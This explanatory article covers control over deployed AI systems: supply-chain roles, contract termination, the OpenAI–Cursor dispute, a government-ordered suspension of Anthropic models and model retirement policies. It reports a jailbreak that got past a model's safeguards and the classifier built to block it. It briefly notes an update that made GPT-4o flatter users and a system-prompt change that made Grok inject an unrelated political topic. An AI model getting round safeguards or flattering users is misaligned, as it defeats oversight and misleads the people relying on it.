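# Who controls an AI system after deployment: maintenance, standards, funding and leverage in disputes

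## The parts of a running AI system and who can decide about each

A company or public authority that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually owns only some of its parts. Another company trained the model, a third may own the computers, and volunteers may maintain some of the software in between. Control after deployment is the practical power to keep the system running, to stop or change it, and to decide what people may use it for. Contracts and laws formally divide that power, but much of it depends on who holds concrete things such as passwords, files and data centres.

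Researchers call this arrangement the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network of organisations, in which one is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. The paper's map draws on more than 13,000 public documents and, after filtering, contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links between them. The search started from 36 large model providers and was in English, so the map covers well-known companies in more detail than it covers users. Users are the ones a stoppage hurts, and following a single request from their end makes it easier to see who can decide what.

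### One request through a benefits office

Suppose a public benefits office with an ordinary setup has given its caseworkers an AI assistant. A caseworker opens a housing support application with a forty-page file attached and asks the assistant which documents are missing. A few seconds later, the assistant returns a list.

The question goes first to the office's own application, a program that its IT staff wrote. The program picks the relevant pages out of the case file, adds the office's standing instructions and packs everything into one request. Here the office has nearly full command. It can switch the program off, reword the instructions or read the logs, all without asking anyone. (If a contractor wrote the program and kept the source code, the office has rather less.)

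The application in turn relies on open-source libraries, ready-made software whose licences let anyone read, copy and alter the code. One library extracts text from scanned documents, and another handles network connections. Each has a maintainer, a person or body with the right to change and release it. The maintainer cannot switch off the copy that the office has already installed, and the office can inspect every line of that copy if it employs someone who understands the code. The maintainer decides what goes into the next release, including whether and how soon to fix a security hole.

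The office's software then sends the request to an API (application programming interface), the interface to a model that someone else hosts. The request includes a key, a string of characters that identifies the office as a customer. Whoever runs the API can cancel that key, which stops the assistant at once even if nothing in the office has changed. The operator can also cap the number of requests, send them to a different version of the model, or block those that break the usage policy, the developer's contractual rules on what customers may do with a model. The office can inspect what it sends and receives, but very little of what happens in between.

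The API gives access to the model, a large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of proprietary models keep the file to themselves and a few partners. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the parties in AI supply chains, describes access to such models as typically running through restricted APIs or exclusive partnerships. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for download, though not necessarily the training data or the code that produced it. If the office had chosen an open-weight model, it could keep a copy on its own machines, test it, alter it and use it for as long as the hardware lasts, and the developer could not take the copy back.

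That independence has drawbacks. Open models may lack long-term support, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* also notes, so the office would have to do its own repairs. Having the weights would not make it easy to find out why the assistant overlooked a missing payslip, because nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights the way a programmer reads code. The developer also cannot take the weights back from people who misuse them. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, in which the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) summarizes the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

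The host is whoever runs the computers that hold the model's weights in memory and answer requests, very often a cloud company that rents out machines in its data centres. It decides on hardware, location and maintenance, and it can close an account or shut the machines down. How much of the traffic it can see depends on the technical set-up and the contract. Developers and hosts divide the work of running the model in several ways, which affects who can cut off whom.

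The last part is the chips. Firms such as Nvidia design them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds machines for making them. These firms ordinarily couldn't stop the caseworker's request, because the chips are already in the host's racks. But they can refuse to sell the host more, or a government can forbid the sale, and the host then can't expand or replace worn-out machines.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how many alternatives exist at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares of a market. The index is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and 2,500 when four firms have equal shares. Usage of the most capable models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below the 1,800 above which United States agencies call a market highly concentrated. Concentration is much higher further upstream.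 High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, the advanced packaging that AI chips require 8,100, and the machines that print leading-edge chips 10,000, because one company makes them all. Akimitsu argues that the main danger upstream is losing an input, which stops production, and that a higher price hardly matters because the input is such a small share of the final cost.

These numbers are less reassuring for the office than they seem. They depend heavily on how the market is defined. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, three non-European companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market. Even if the three were equal in size, their shares alone would put the index for Europe above 1,600. More importantly, an office whose application works with only one model on one cloud has one supplier today, however many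 firms compete for new customers.

### Roles, and companies that hold several

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides which versions exist. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product, which here is the benefits office. Two other parties, standards bodies and funders, do not handle the request. A standards body writes and publishes shared technical rules, for instance on the format in which programs exchange data or the tests that a supplier should document. A funder pays for development, maintenance, standards work or a deployment, and can stop paying. The ministry that finances the office's assistant is a funder, and so is an investor in the company that trained the model. Governments make binding law and are also large customers.

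A single company often has several of these roles. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, provides models to others, and deploys its own chatbot. Amazon rents out cloud computing, is one of the 36 model providers from which the map began, and agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A public office that used Claude on Amazon's cloud would therefore have a host that both finances the developer and competes with it. In a dispute, it would matter a good deal which of these interests Amazon put first, and the office would be unlikely to learn this from its contract.

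Deployers can also take on a second role. Many fine-tune a model, which means they continue its training on examples from their own field. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls those who modify models in this way "downstream developers" and estimates that there are thousands of them. It also notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reportedly hosts over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the provider contributes the base model and computing, while the downstream firm contributes specialised data and expertise. If the benefits office had a proprietary model fine-tuned on ten thousand past decisions under these terms, it would have paid for a version that exists only on the provider's machines.

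### Owning a thing and being able to run it

The fine-tuned model is one example of a wider gap between legal ownership and operational control, the practical ability to run, stop, change or inspect a system. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) draws this distinction for data centres and the optical networks between them. Legal sovereignty concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, while operational sovereignty is the ability to observe a system's state, decide what to do, check the decision and carry it out. An operator can own all its infrastructure and still lack operational sovereignty if it depends on outside providers to monitor the equipment or execute commands. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how common the gap is, but the distinction applies to a small deployer at least as well as to an owner of data centres.

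If the API starts returning an error for every request from the benefits office, the office still owns the case files, the application and the standing instructions, and its contract has eleven months left. To produce a list of missing documents, however, somebody has to load the weights onto suitable machines, and the office has neither the weights nor the machines. The contract may well entitle it to a refund or damages, and a court might even order the supplier to resume the service, but a legal remedy would take weeks or months, and applicants are already waiting.

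Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that rules on where data must be stored do not reduce dependence on foreign clouds, APIs and pre-trained models. They add that a model that starts under local control may later become dependent on outside parties through updates and connections to external services. An audit that was correct on the day of purchase can therefore be out of date within a year.

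The European Commission distinguishes legal from operational control when it buys cloud services. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* scores providers on eight objectives, including legal sovereignty and operational sovereignty, and assigns levels from 0 to 4. At level 1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce in practice, and parties outside the EU have exclusive control of the service. A provider's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, so a high level on legal sovereignty cannot make up for a low one on operational sovereignty. The Commission used the framework in a EUR 180 million tender for cloud services, which it awarded to four providers in April 2026 (European Commission, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained*, 2026). The tender required at least level 2, at which the service should keep running if the provider loses access to the underlying technology, but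 without further updates or security patches. The Commission regards level 4, complete EU control, as out of reach for now because of existing dependence on chips and hardware.

The levels measure control from outside the EU. That is a reasonable concern for a public buyer, but the benefits office's concern is broader, because a local supplier under the same law and with an excellent score can cancel a key just as quickly as one outside the EU.

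### Who decides what the contract leaves out

A careful deployer will try to close the gap with a contract that sets a level of service, a notice period and a price. The contract cannot close it completely, because nobody can foresee every situation, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time and lawyers' fees. The economists Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the others. They define ownership as holding the residual rights of control.

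Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants a second print run, but the contract doesn't cover one. Whoever owns the press decides whether it happens. In the formal model, two firms sign a contract at date 0, and each then makes investments that are worth more inside the relationship than outside it. At date 1 they face decisions that were too complicated to describe in advance, and the owner of each asset has the right to make them. The firms can still renegotiate, and because the model assumes this costs nothing, they always reach an efficient result. But the owner takes a larger share of the gain, and because both firms expect this from the start, ownership affects how much each is willing to invest.

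*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces the owner's power to a single right, that of excluding others from the asset. In one of its examples, a chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is useful only aboard one yacht, where a rich customer values it at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later needs the agreement of both skipper and customer. An equal three-way split gives him 80, less than the learning would cost, so he does not bother. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, and a two-way split gives the chef 120, which covers his cost. A benefits office that spends a year training staff and rewriting procedures around somebody else's model is in the same position as the chef on the skipper's yacht, because another party can shut it out of the only place where that work is useful.

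Hart and Moore draw a further contrast that suits AI services well. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest of the firm. A customer who buys a service can only stop dealing with the whole firm, its people and its assets together. Say that a new version of the model handles disability claims badly and that the contract has no clause on keeping the old one. With its own copy of the weights, the office would simply stay on the old version. As a customer of an API it can ask, or it can leave. (A supplier's standard terms may of course reserve the right to change versions, in which case the contract has no gap, and the office signed the answer away at the beginning.)

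The theory needs one adjustment to fit AI. Grossman and Hart do not distinguish ownership from control, and come close to defining one as the other. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, a later paper in the same field, objects that such models implicitly assume perfect enforcement of residual rights, when enforcement is costly and others may capture part of an asset's value. The objection applies to AI. A developer may hold every legal right in an open-weight model but be unable to stop anyone who has downloaded it from using it, while a host with no rights in the weights on its machines may be the party that can switch the model off. So in the hours and weeks after something goes wrong, whoever has operational control decides what the contract leaves open. The law may correct the result later, and that prospect has some influence on how the parties bargain.

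The table sets out what each role can ordinarily do by itself. A company with several roles adds up the rows.

| Role | Stop | Change | Set rules | Withhold money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can end access through its own API; cannot recall published weights | Trains new model versions and ends support for old ones | Usage policy | Only if it also funds others |
| Deployer | Can switch off its own application | Application, instructions, choice of model | Rules for its own staff and users | Can stop paying suppliers |
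| Host | Can close an account or shut down machines | Hardware and the software that serves the model | Terms of service | Only if it also invests |
| Maintainer | Can stop issuing releases; installed copies keep running | Official version of the software | Conditions for accepting contributions | No |
| Standards body | No | Only by revising a standard that others follow | Technical rules, binding once a law or contract adopts them | No |
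| Funder | Indirectly, by ending support | Indirectly, through conditions | Conditions of a grant, contract or investment | Yes |
| Government | By law or order, within its jurisdiction | By requiring changes | Law and purchasing terms | Yes, as buyer or funder |

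## Stopping access to a model

The benefits office could have bought its assistant in three versions. One sends requests to the developer's API, another to the same developer's model hosted by a cloud company, and the third to an open-weight model on machines in the office's server room. Caseworkers would hardly notice the difference until somebody decided to end the service.

### Where the weights are

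With the developer's API, the developer both holds the weights and checks the key on every request. It can cancel one customer's key or take the model offline for everyone within seconds. The office keeps whatever is on its own machines, including stored answers, but loses the model and any fine-tuned version. Even when OpenAI retires a base model on a planned date, its fine-tuned versions stop the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

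Buying a model through a cloud company complicates this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude models, and an office that buys Claude from one of them gets its key and its bill from that company. The cloud company can switch off the model alone or suspend the whole account, which might also cut off access to the case files if the office stores them there. The developer usually can't cancel the office's key, but it can withdraw the model from the cloud altogether. Either company can therefore end the service, about as fast as a single supplier could. The office does get some protection from a dispute with the developer, and sometimes a different timetable, because Amazon and Google set their own end dates for Claude models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

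If the weights are on the office's own machines, no outside company can switch the model off. According to TecAdmin, an open model on one's own server never gets retired. That is true of the weights, but the machines and libraries around them can still be retired. The people who can end the service are mostly the office's managers, its IT staff, and the ministry that pays for it. A court or government can still forbid the office to use the model, but it has to address the order to the office, which would still have the weights and its fine-tuned version.

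Some deployers run open weights on rented machines. The host can still shut the machines down within minutes, but a deployer with a second copy of the weights can load it onto another company's hardware. The move might take hours or days, or longer if suitable chips are scarce.

### What entitles a supplier to stop

Contracts specify when a supplier may cut off access to a model. The obvious ground is a breach of the usage policy. Standard terms usually let a developer or host suspend an account immediately if it suspects a breach, a security problem or a legal risk, and establish the facts afterwards. Suspension is in theory temporary, whereas termination ends the contract, but a caseworker sees the same error message in both cases. An automated filter for violent content may also wrongly flag housing applications that describe domestic violence, because it may not account for who is describing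 the violence and why.

Many contracts also let either side end the agreement without giving a reason, as long as it gives notice. The deployer then has only the notice period to find, test and approve a replacement. A software start-up might manage this in thirty days, but a public authority that has to run a tender probably can't.

A change-of-control clause lets one party end the contract if the other gets a new owner. Suppliers want it because they agreed to deal with a particular company, and a rival could buy that company. The right commonly lapses if the supplier doesn't use it within a set period, so a supplier with doubts about a new owner has a reason to give notice early and negotiate later.

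Some grounds for stopping access are unrelated to the customer's conduct. Developers refuse service in certain countries for legal, security or commercial reasons. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restriction to any company, anywhere in the world, that is more than half owned by people or entities from unsupported regions such as China. Under such a rule, a deployer can lose access because its shareholders have changed, even if it hasn't relocated.

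Open-weight models also have conditions in their licences. The Apache 2.0 licence, which several developers use, lets anyone run, alter and sell the model indefinitely, subject to a few obligations such as keeping the copyright notices. Meta's licence for its Llama models is stricter. It incorporates a usage policy, requires very large companies to ask for a separate licence, and allows Meta to terminate the agreement after a breach, after which the user must delete the model. To enforce the deletion, Meta would have to discover the breach and go to court, and the model would keep working in the meantime. This matters less for a public authority, which can hardly continue to use software that it knows it has no licence for.

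### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI used a change-of-control clause in August 2026 against Cursor, a tool for writing software with models from several developers, after the rocket company SpaceX bought Cursor. In April, SpaceX had agreed to help Cursor train models and had taken an option to buy the company for $60 billion by the end of the year, or else pay $10 billion for the collaboration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It completed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, in February (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*), so the purchase made a customer of OpenAI part of a competitor.

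OpenAI notified SpaceX two weeks later, on 28 August, that it intended to end the contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives 12 November as the proposed shutoff date. This was eleven weeks away, the longest notice the contract allowed, and Cursor could choose an earlier date. Existing models would remain available until the shutoff, but OpenAI would supply no future ones, and its next flagship model, Astra, was about to be released. Programmers choose a tool like Cursor partly for its access to the newest models, and Cursor's users lost the prospect of new OpenAI models on the day of the announcement.

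OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. OpenAI said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The xAI violation concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The worry is plausible because a coding tool passes on many outputs, and Cursor's new owner trains competing models. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor had also taken part in training Grok. But the notice names no breach by Cursor itself, which had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, and was in a long public feud with Musk. The text of the notice is not enough to determine whether caution or hostility towards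 a competitor weighed more in the decision.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell played down the damage. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports him as saying that OpenAI served five percent of the tool's customers; others reported the figure as a share of traffic. Either figure describes Cursor as a whole, and a team that had built its working habits around an OpenAI model depended on OpenAI for much more of its work. Truell also said that the two companies were talking. The technology site tbreak quoted him as saying that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". Musk responded, "I couldn't care less", according to Euronext.

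Tom Brown, a co-founder of another supplier, Anthropic, immediately said that his company would continue to increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic was both a supplier to the new owner, SpaceX, and its customer. It had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, apparently for the use of its data centres, according to a CNBC report that News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) cites.

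Programmers who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models could also get their own API key from OpenAI, enter it in Cursor and pay the standard price, Constantin notes. Cursor accepted keys for cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure, which hosts OpenAI models, as well. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, pointed out that this would not have replaced everything, because several of Cursor's most convenient features need model access that runs through Cursor itself. The use of personal keys also raises a question about OpenAI's reasoning, because the answers still appear in software that SpaceX owns, even though the programmer is OpenAI's direct customer and OpenAI can cancel the key. Ending the contract would have reduced the flow of outputs to a competitor but not stopped it.

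In the end, OpenAI did not cut access. On 12 November it extended the deadline without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that lets the tool offer OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and the details of the protections are not public either. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue before a stock market listing, or that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders can't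 tell whether OpenAI solved the problem it described in August or stopped insisting on a solution.

Windsurf, a coding tool that competes with Cursor, had much less time to prepare than Cursor's customers did. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Varun Mohan, the company's chief executive at the time, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf bought some capacity for the same models from other hosts, but not enough, and it removed Claude from its free plan except for users who supplied their own API keys. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to reserve it for lasting partners.

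The OpenAI purchase then fell through. Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access to Claude. Anthropic had acted on an expected change of ownership, whereas OpenAI waited until SpaceX had completed its purchase and a contract clause applied. The Windsurf case also illustrates that a second cloud host for the same model is of little use in an emergency if it has no spare machines. A sudden cut sends all the affected demand to the other hosts in the same week.

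### The suspension of Fable 5

The Cursor case involved only companies with contracts to bargain over, but a stoppage in June 2026 came from a government order rather than a contract dispute. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received an order from the United States Department of Commerce, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required an export licence for any foreign person's access to either model, according to News Anyway, which cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Fortune (2026) reported that it applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

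The government's order barred foreigners from using the two models. It did not mention American users, but they lost access too. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it decided that the only safe way to comply was to suspend both models for everyone. Its other models continued to work, so a benefits office still using the older Claude Opus 4.8 would have noticed no change.

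The government issued the order because of a suspected jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly shared a report on it with the administration, and the White House was worried about Chinese access to the model. Accounts of the jailbreak's severity differ. RANE describes it as opening access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses, and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest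 in presenting the flaw as minor, so its severity is hard to judge from outside.

Amazon's role is awkward because it hosts Anthropic's models, invests in the company and competes with it. A host is well placed to find a flaw and arguably has a duty to report it, but Amazon's report preceded the withdrawal of a rival's best model. The public accounts do not establish that commercial interest played any part.

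On 26 June, after negotiations in Washington, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique. The company put its success rate at more than 99%, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, but conceded that it would also block more legitimate programming work. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so customers got back a somewhat different service.

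Customers who bought Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access, and Anthropic restored it only after restoring its own channels. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who calls access to such models "conditional infrastructure" and warns that using several clouds does not protect a business from an order aimed at the developer. Having a second developer would have helped, provided that the government did not restrict its models as well. DW reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. With such controls, American users might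 keep access under the next order of this kind, but foreign users would still lose it.

### A slower procedure in Europe

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had a comparable power over the European market, but must follow more procedure to use it. The power comes from Article 93 of the EU's AI Act and covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties under the Act, such as those on documentation and copyright. It can demand that the developer reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model.

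The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can accept binding commitments instead of imposing a measure against systemic risk. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. This process gives a deployer more warning than a letter on a Friday afternoon, but weeks of dialogue would be too slow if a jailbreak really did let strangers hack into hospitals or power stations.

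Recalling a model has little effect once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, but governments can put pressure on the companies that deploy it. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated, Cursor told them that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models, UA.News reports, and the committees' report proposes banning such models from federal systems and contracts. Moonshot had not withdrawn anything and Cursor's copy of the weights still worked, but that may not matter to a company that wants federal customers.

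### Microsoft, public pressure and sanctions

Microsoft's stoppages in 2025 had more to do with who was using its cloud than with any particular model. That August, the *Guardian* and two Israeli and Palestinian publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft employees were already protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited the company's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

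Smith said that the reviewers had not looked at the customer's data, to respect its privacy, and had relied on Microsoft's own business records. Those records supported parts of the newspaper's account. Microsoft learned from journalists of a use that its own terms prohibited, which suggests that a host can know very little about what a large customer does on its machines. The cut was narrow, and other Israeli government contracts continued. It was also late, because according to the *Guardian* the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the August article.

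In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the court, but it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services.

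These statements are consistent if the prosecutor lost his email account while the court kept its contract. They leave open whether Microsoft or the court disconnected the account, and how free either was to refuse. The service was email rather than AI, but European governments took note because they buy email, storage and AI models from the same few American companies. It mattered little to them who had disconnected the account if US sanctions could lead to a prosecutor in The Hague losing his email.

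### Safety against continuity

Suppliers have a good argument for keeping the power to cut off access. A developer can't foresee every misuse or build safeguards that nobody can get round. In its statement on Fable 5, Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably out of reach for any provider at present, so it relies partly on monitoring to detect successful attacks and shut them down quickly. A developer that promised never to interrupt a customer would give up part of that defence. The power also lets developers enforce contract terms without waiting for a court. If a customer secretly trains a rival model on the outputs of a developer's model, a lawsuit may take years, and the rival model will be on the market long before the judgment.

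Deployers reply that the people harmed when access stops have usually done nothing wrong. Programmers who used Cursor had not broken Twitter's contract, and American users of Fable 5 were not the target of the order. A deployer has also spent money on training, testing and connecting a service that it can't move quickly. If suppliers can end a service for commercial reasons and call them safety reasons, customers have to treat every supplier as a possible competitor, and some won't build on the model at all.

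The two sides mostly have different situations in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to. If someone is using an account to attack a power grid, even a few hours' notice would be absurd. If a supplier fears what a new owner might do, it can usually wait some weeks and restrict only the riskiest models. OpenAI did much the same with Cursor. It withheld Astra at once but kept supplying the older models for eleven weeks, and then past its own deadline, which makes it hard to believe that those models posed an urgent danger. In the Windsurf case, Anthropic cited strategy and scarce computing capacity rather than safety, so it is hard to see what five days' notice achieved that thirty would not have.

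To stop access more precisely, a supplier needs to know more about its customers. Microsoft could disable particular services for one unit because it knew which subscriptions belonged to the defence ministry. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so everybody lost Fable 5. But collecting more information can reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that the policy had lost it goodwill. A benefits office might prefer a supplier that knows less about its applicants and accept the risk of a less precise stop.

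Anthropic agrees that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". API customers could reasonably ask for a similar process before a developer closes their accounts. According to Mohan, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice.

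## Changing and retiring model versions

Few deployers lose access as suddenly as Windsurf did, but nearly all eventually have to cope with a new model, because developers release new versions every few months and withdraw the old ones. The benefits office may keep its account, contract and API key and still find that the assistant reads payslips differently after a change of model.

### What can change behind an API

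A change to the weights has the widest effects, because further training may change any answer, including answers unrelated to the purpose of the training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. API customers can also receive new weights if they use an alias, a model name that points to whichever version the developer currently recommends. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at one model in January 2026 and at another in May, so a program that used it changed models twice in four months without anyone editing it.

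A system prompt is text the model receives before the user's question, with instructions on its role and tone. The benefits office writes its own, but people who use a finished chatbot depend on the system prompt set by the company that runs it. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

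Developers can also adjust the filters that check requests and answers, as Anthropic did before it brought back Fable 5, or change which model answers a request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it added a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model.

Customers pay by the token, which is a word or part of one, so their costs can rise even if the price list stays the same. From 15 December 2026 Google is to send all requests for its Gemini 4 Argon model to Gemini 4 Carbon at the same price per token, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Carbon may generate more text while it works through a complex task, and customers pay for that text. Carbon's price per token had also doubled on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended. A lower rate limit, or cap on requests, would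 amount to a partial stoppage every Monday if most of the office's applications arrive on Monday mornings.

### Version pinning

A deployer can avoid some of these changes through version pinning, which means fixing a system to one named model version so that updates do not change its behaviour. For example, OpenAI's name gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to the GPT-5 of 7 August 2025, and a program that requests it should get the same weights until OpenAI withdraws them. Pinning does not fix the price or the filters, and the office has to trust that the name still refers to the same weights.

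A provider can redirect requests for one model to another. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 as "generally available", the label for models ready for ordinary business use. On 8 October, it announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers who had pinned the old name got answers from the new model. The introductory price that Google had advertised for 3.7 Flash still had almost three months to run.

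Customers who used Gemini 2.5 Pro had a little more warning. On 18 September, Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users but told them that the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot, Google announced on 2 November that from 1 December it would send requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash and charge the newer model's rates. Google warned that some programs would need changes first, because 3.8 Flash does not accept certain settings that 2.5 Pro did. In June, Google had recommended a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement in *Gemini deprecations*.

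OpenAI and Anthropic instead let requests for a retired model fail. An error message is worse for the people waiting that day, but the office knows that something has happened. With rerouting, the caseworker still gets a list of missing documents, but it comes from a model that nobody at the office has tested, and the caseworker may send a family to find a certificate that is already in the file. Rerouting is probably the better choice for a tool that drafts routine emails, but an error is safer when the tool is used for decisions about benefits.

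A deployer that pins a version of a model hosted by someone else can use it only until its retirement date, after which the developer or host no longer serves that version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that users then have to migrate and researchers lose models they are still studying. A deployer with its own copy of the weights can keep using the version after that date.

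### How much notice developers give

OpenAI and Anthropic promise API customers a minimum period of notice before retiring a model. Google promises "advance notice" of the exact retirement date without saying how much, and the dates it publishes beforehand are only the earliest on which a model might be retired.

| Developer | Minimum notice | Example | Requests after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
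| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants; previews may get as little as two weeks | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November 2026 | Fail |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: notice on 18 February 2026, shutdown on 1 June 2026 | Fail, or go to a newer model |

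OpenAI promises the longest notice, six months, but has not always given it. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. Both appear to be generally available models. The policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cited neither when it listed the dates. Google's notice can be much shorter. In June 2026 it gave users of three Veo video models 15 days.

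Anthropic's 60 days are short compared with six months, but Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. A customer who adopted Claude Opus 5.5 at its launch in September 2026 knew that it would stay available until at least 22 September 2027. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, and tells those who use a cloud platform to look up their dates themselves.

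A company can retire a model from its chatbot without retiring it from its API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but API customers could keep using it for another eleven months. As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI had set no API shutdown date for the main GPT-5.5 model, so deployers could keep using it through the API regardless of which models ChatGPT offered.

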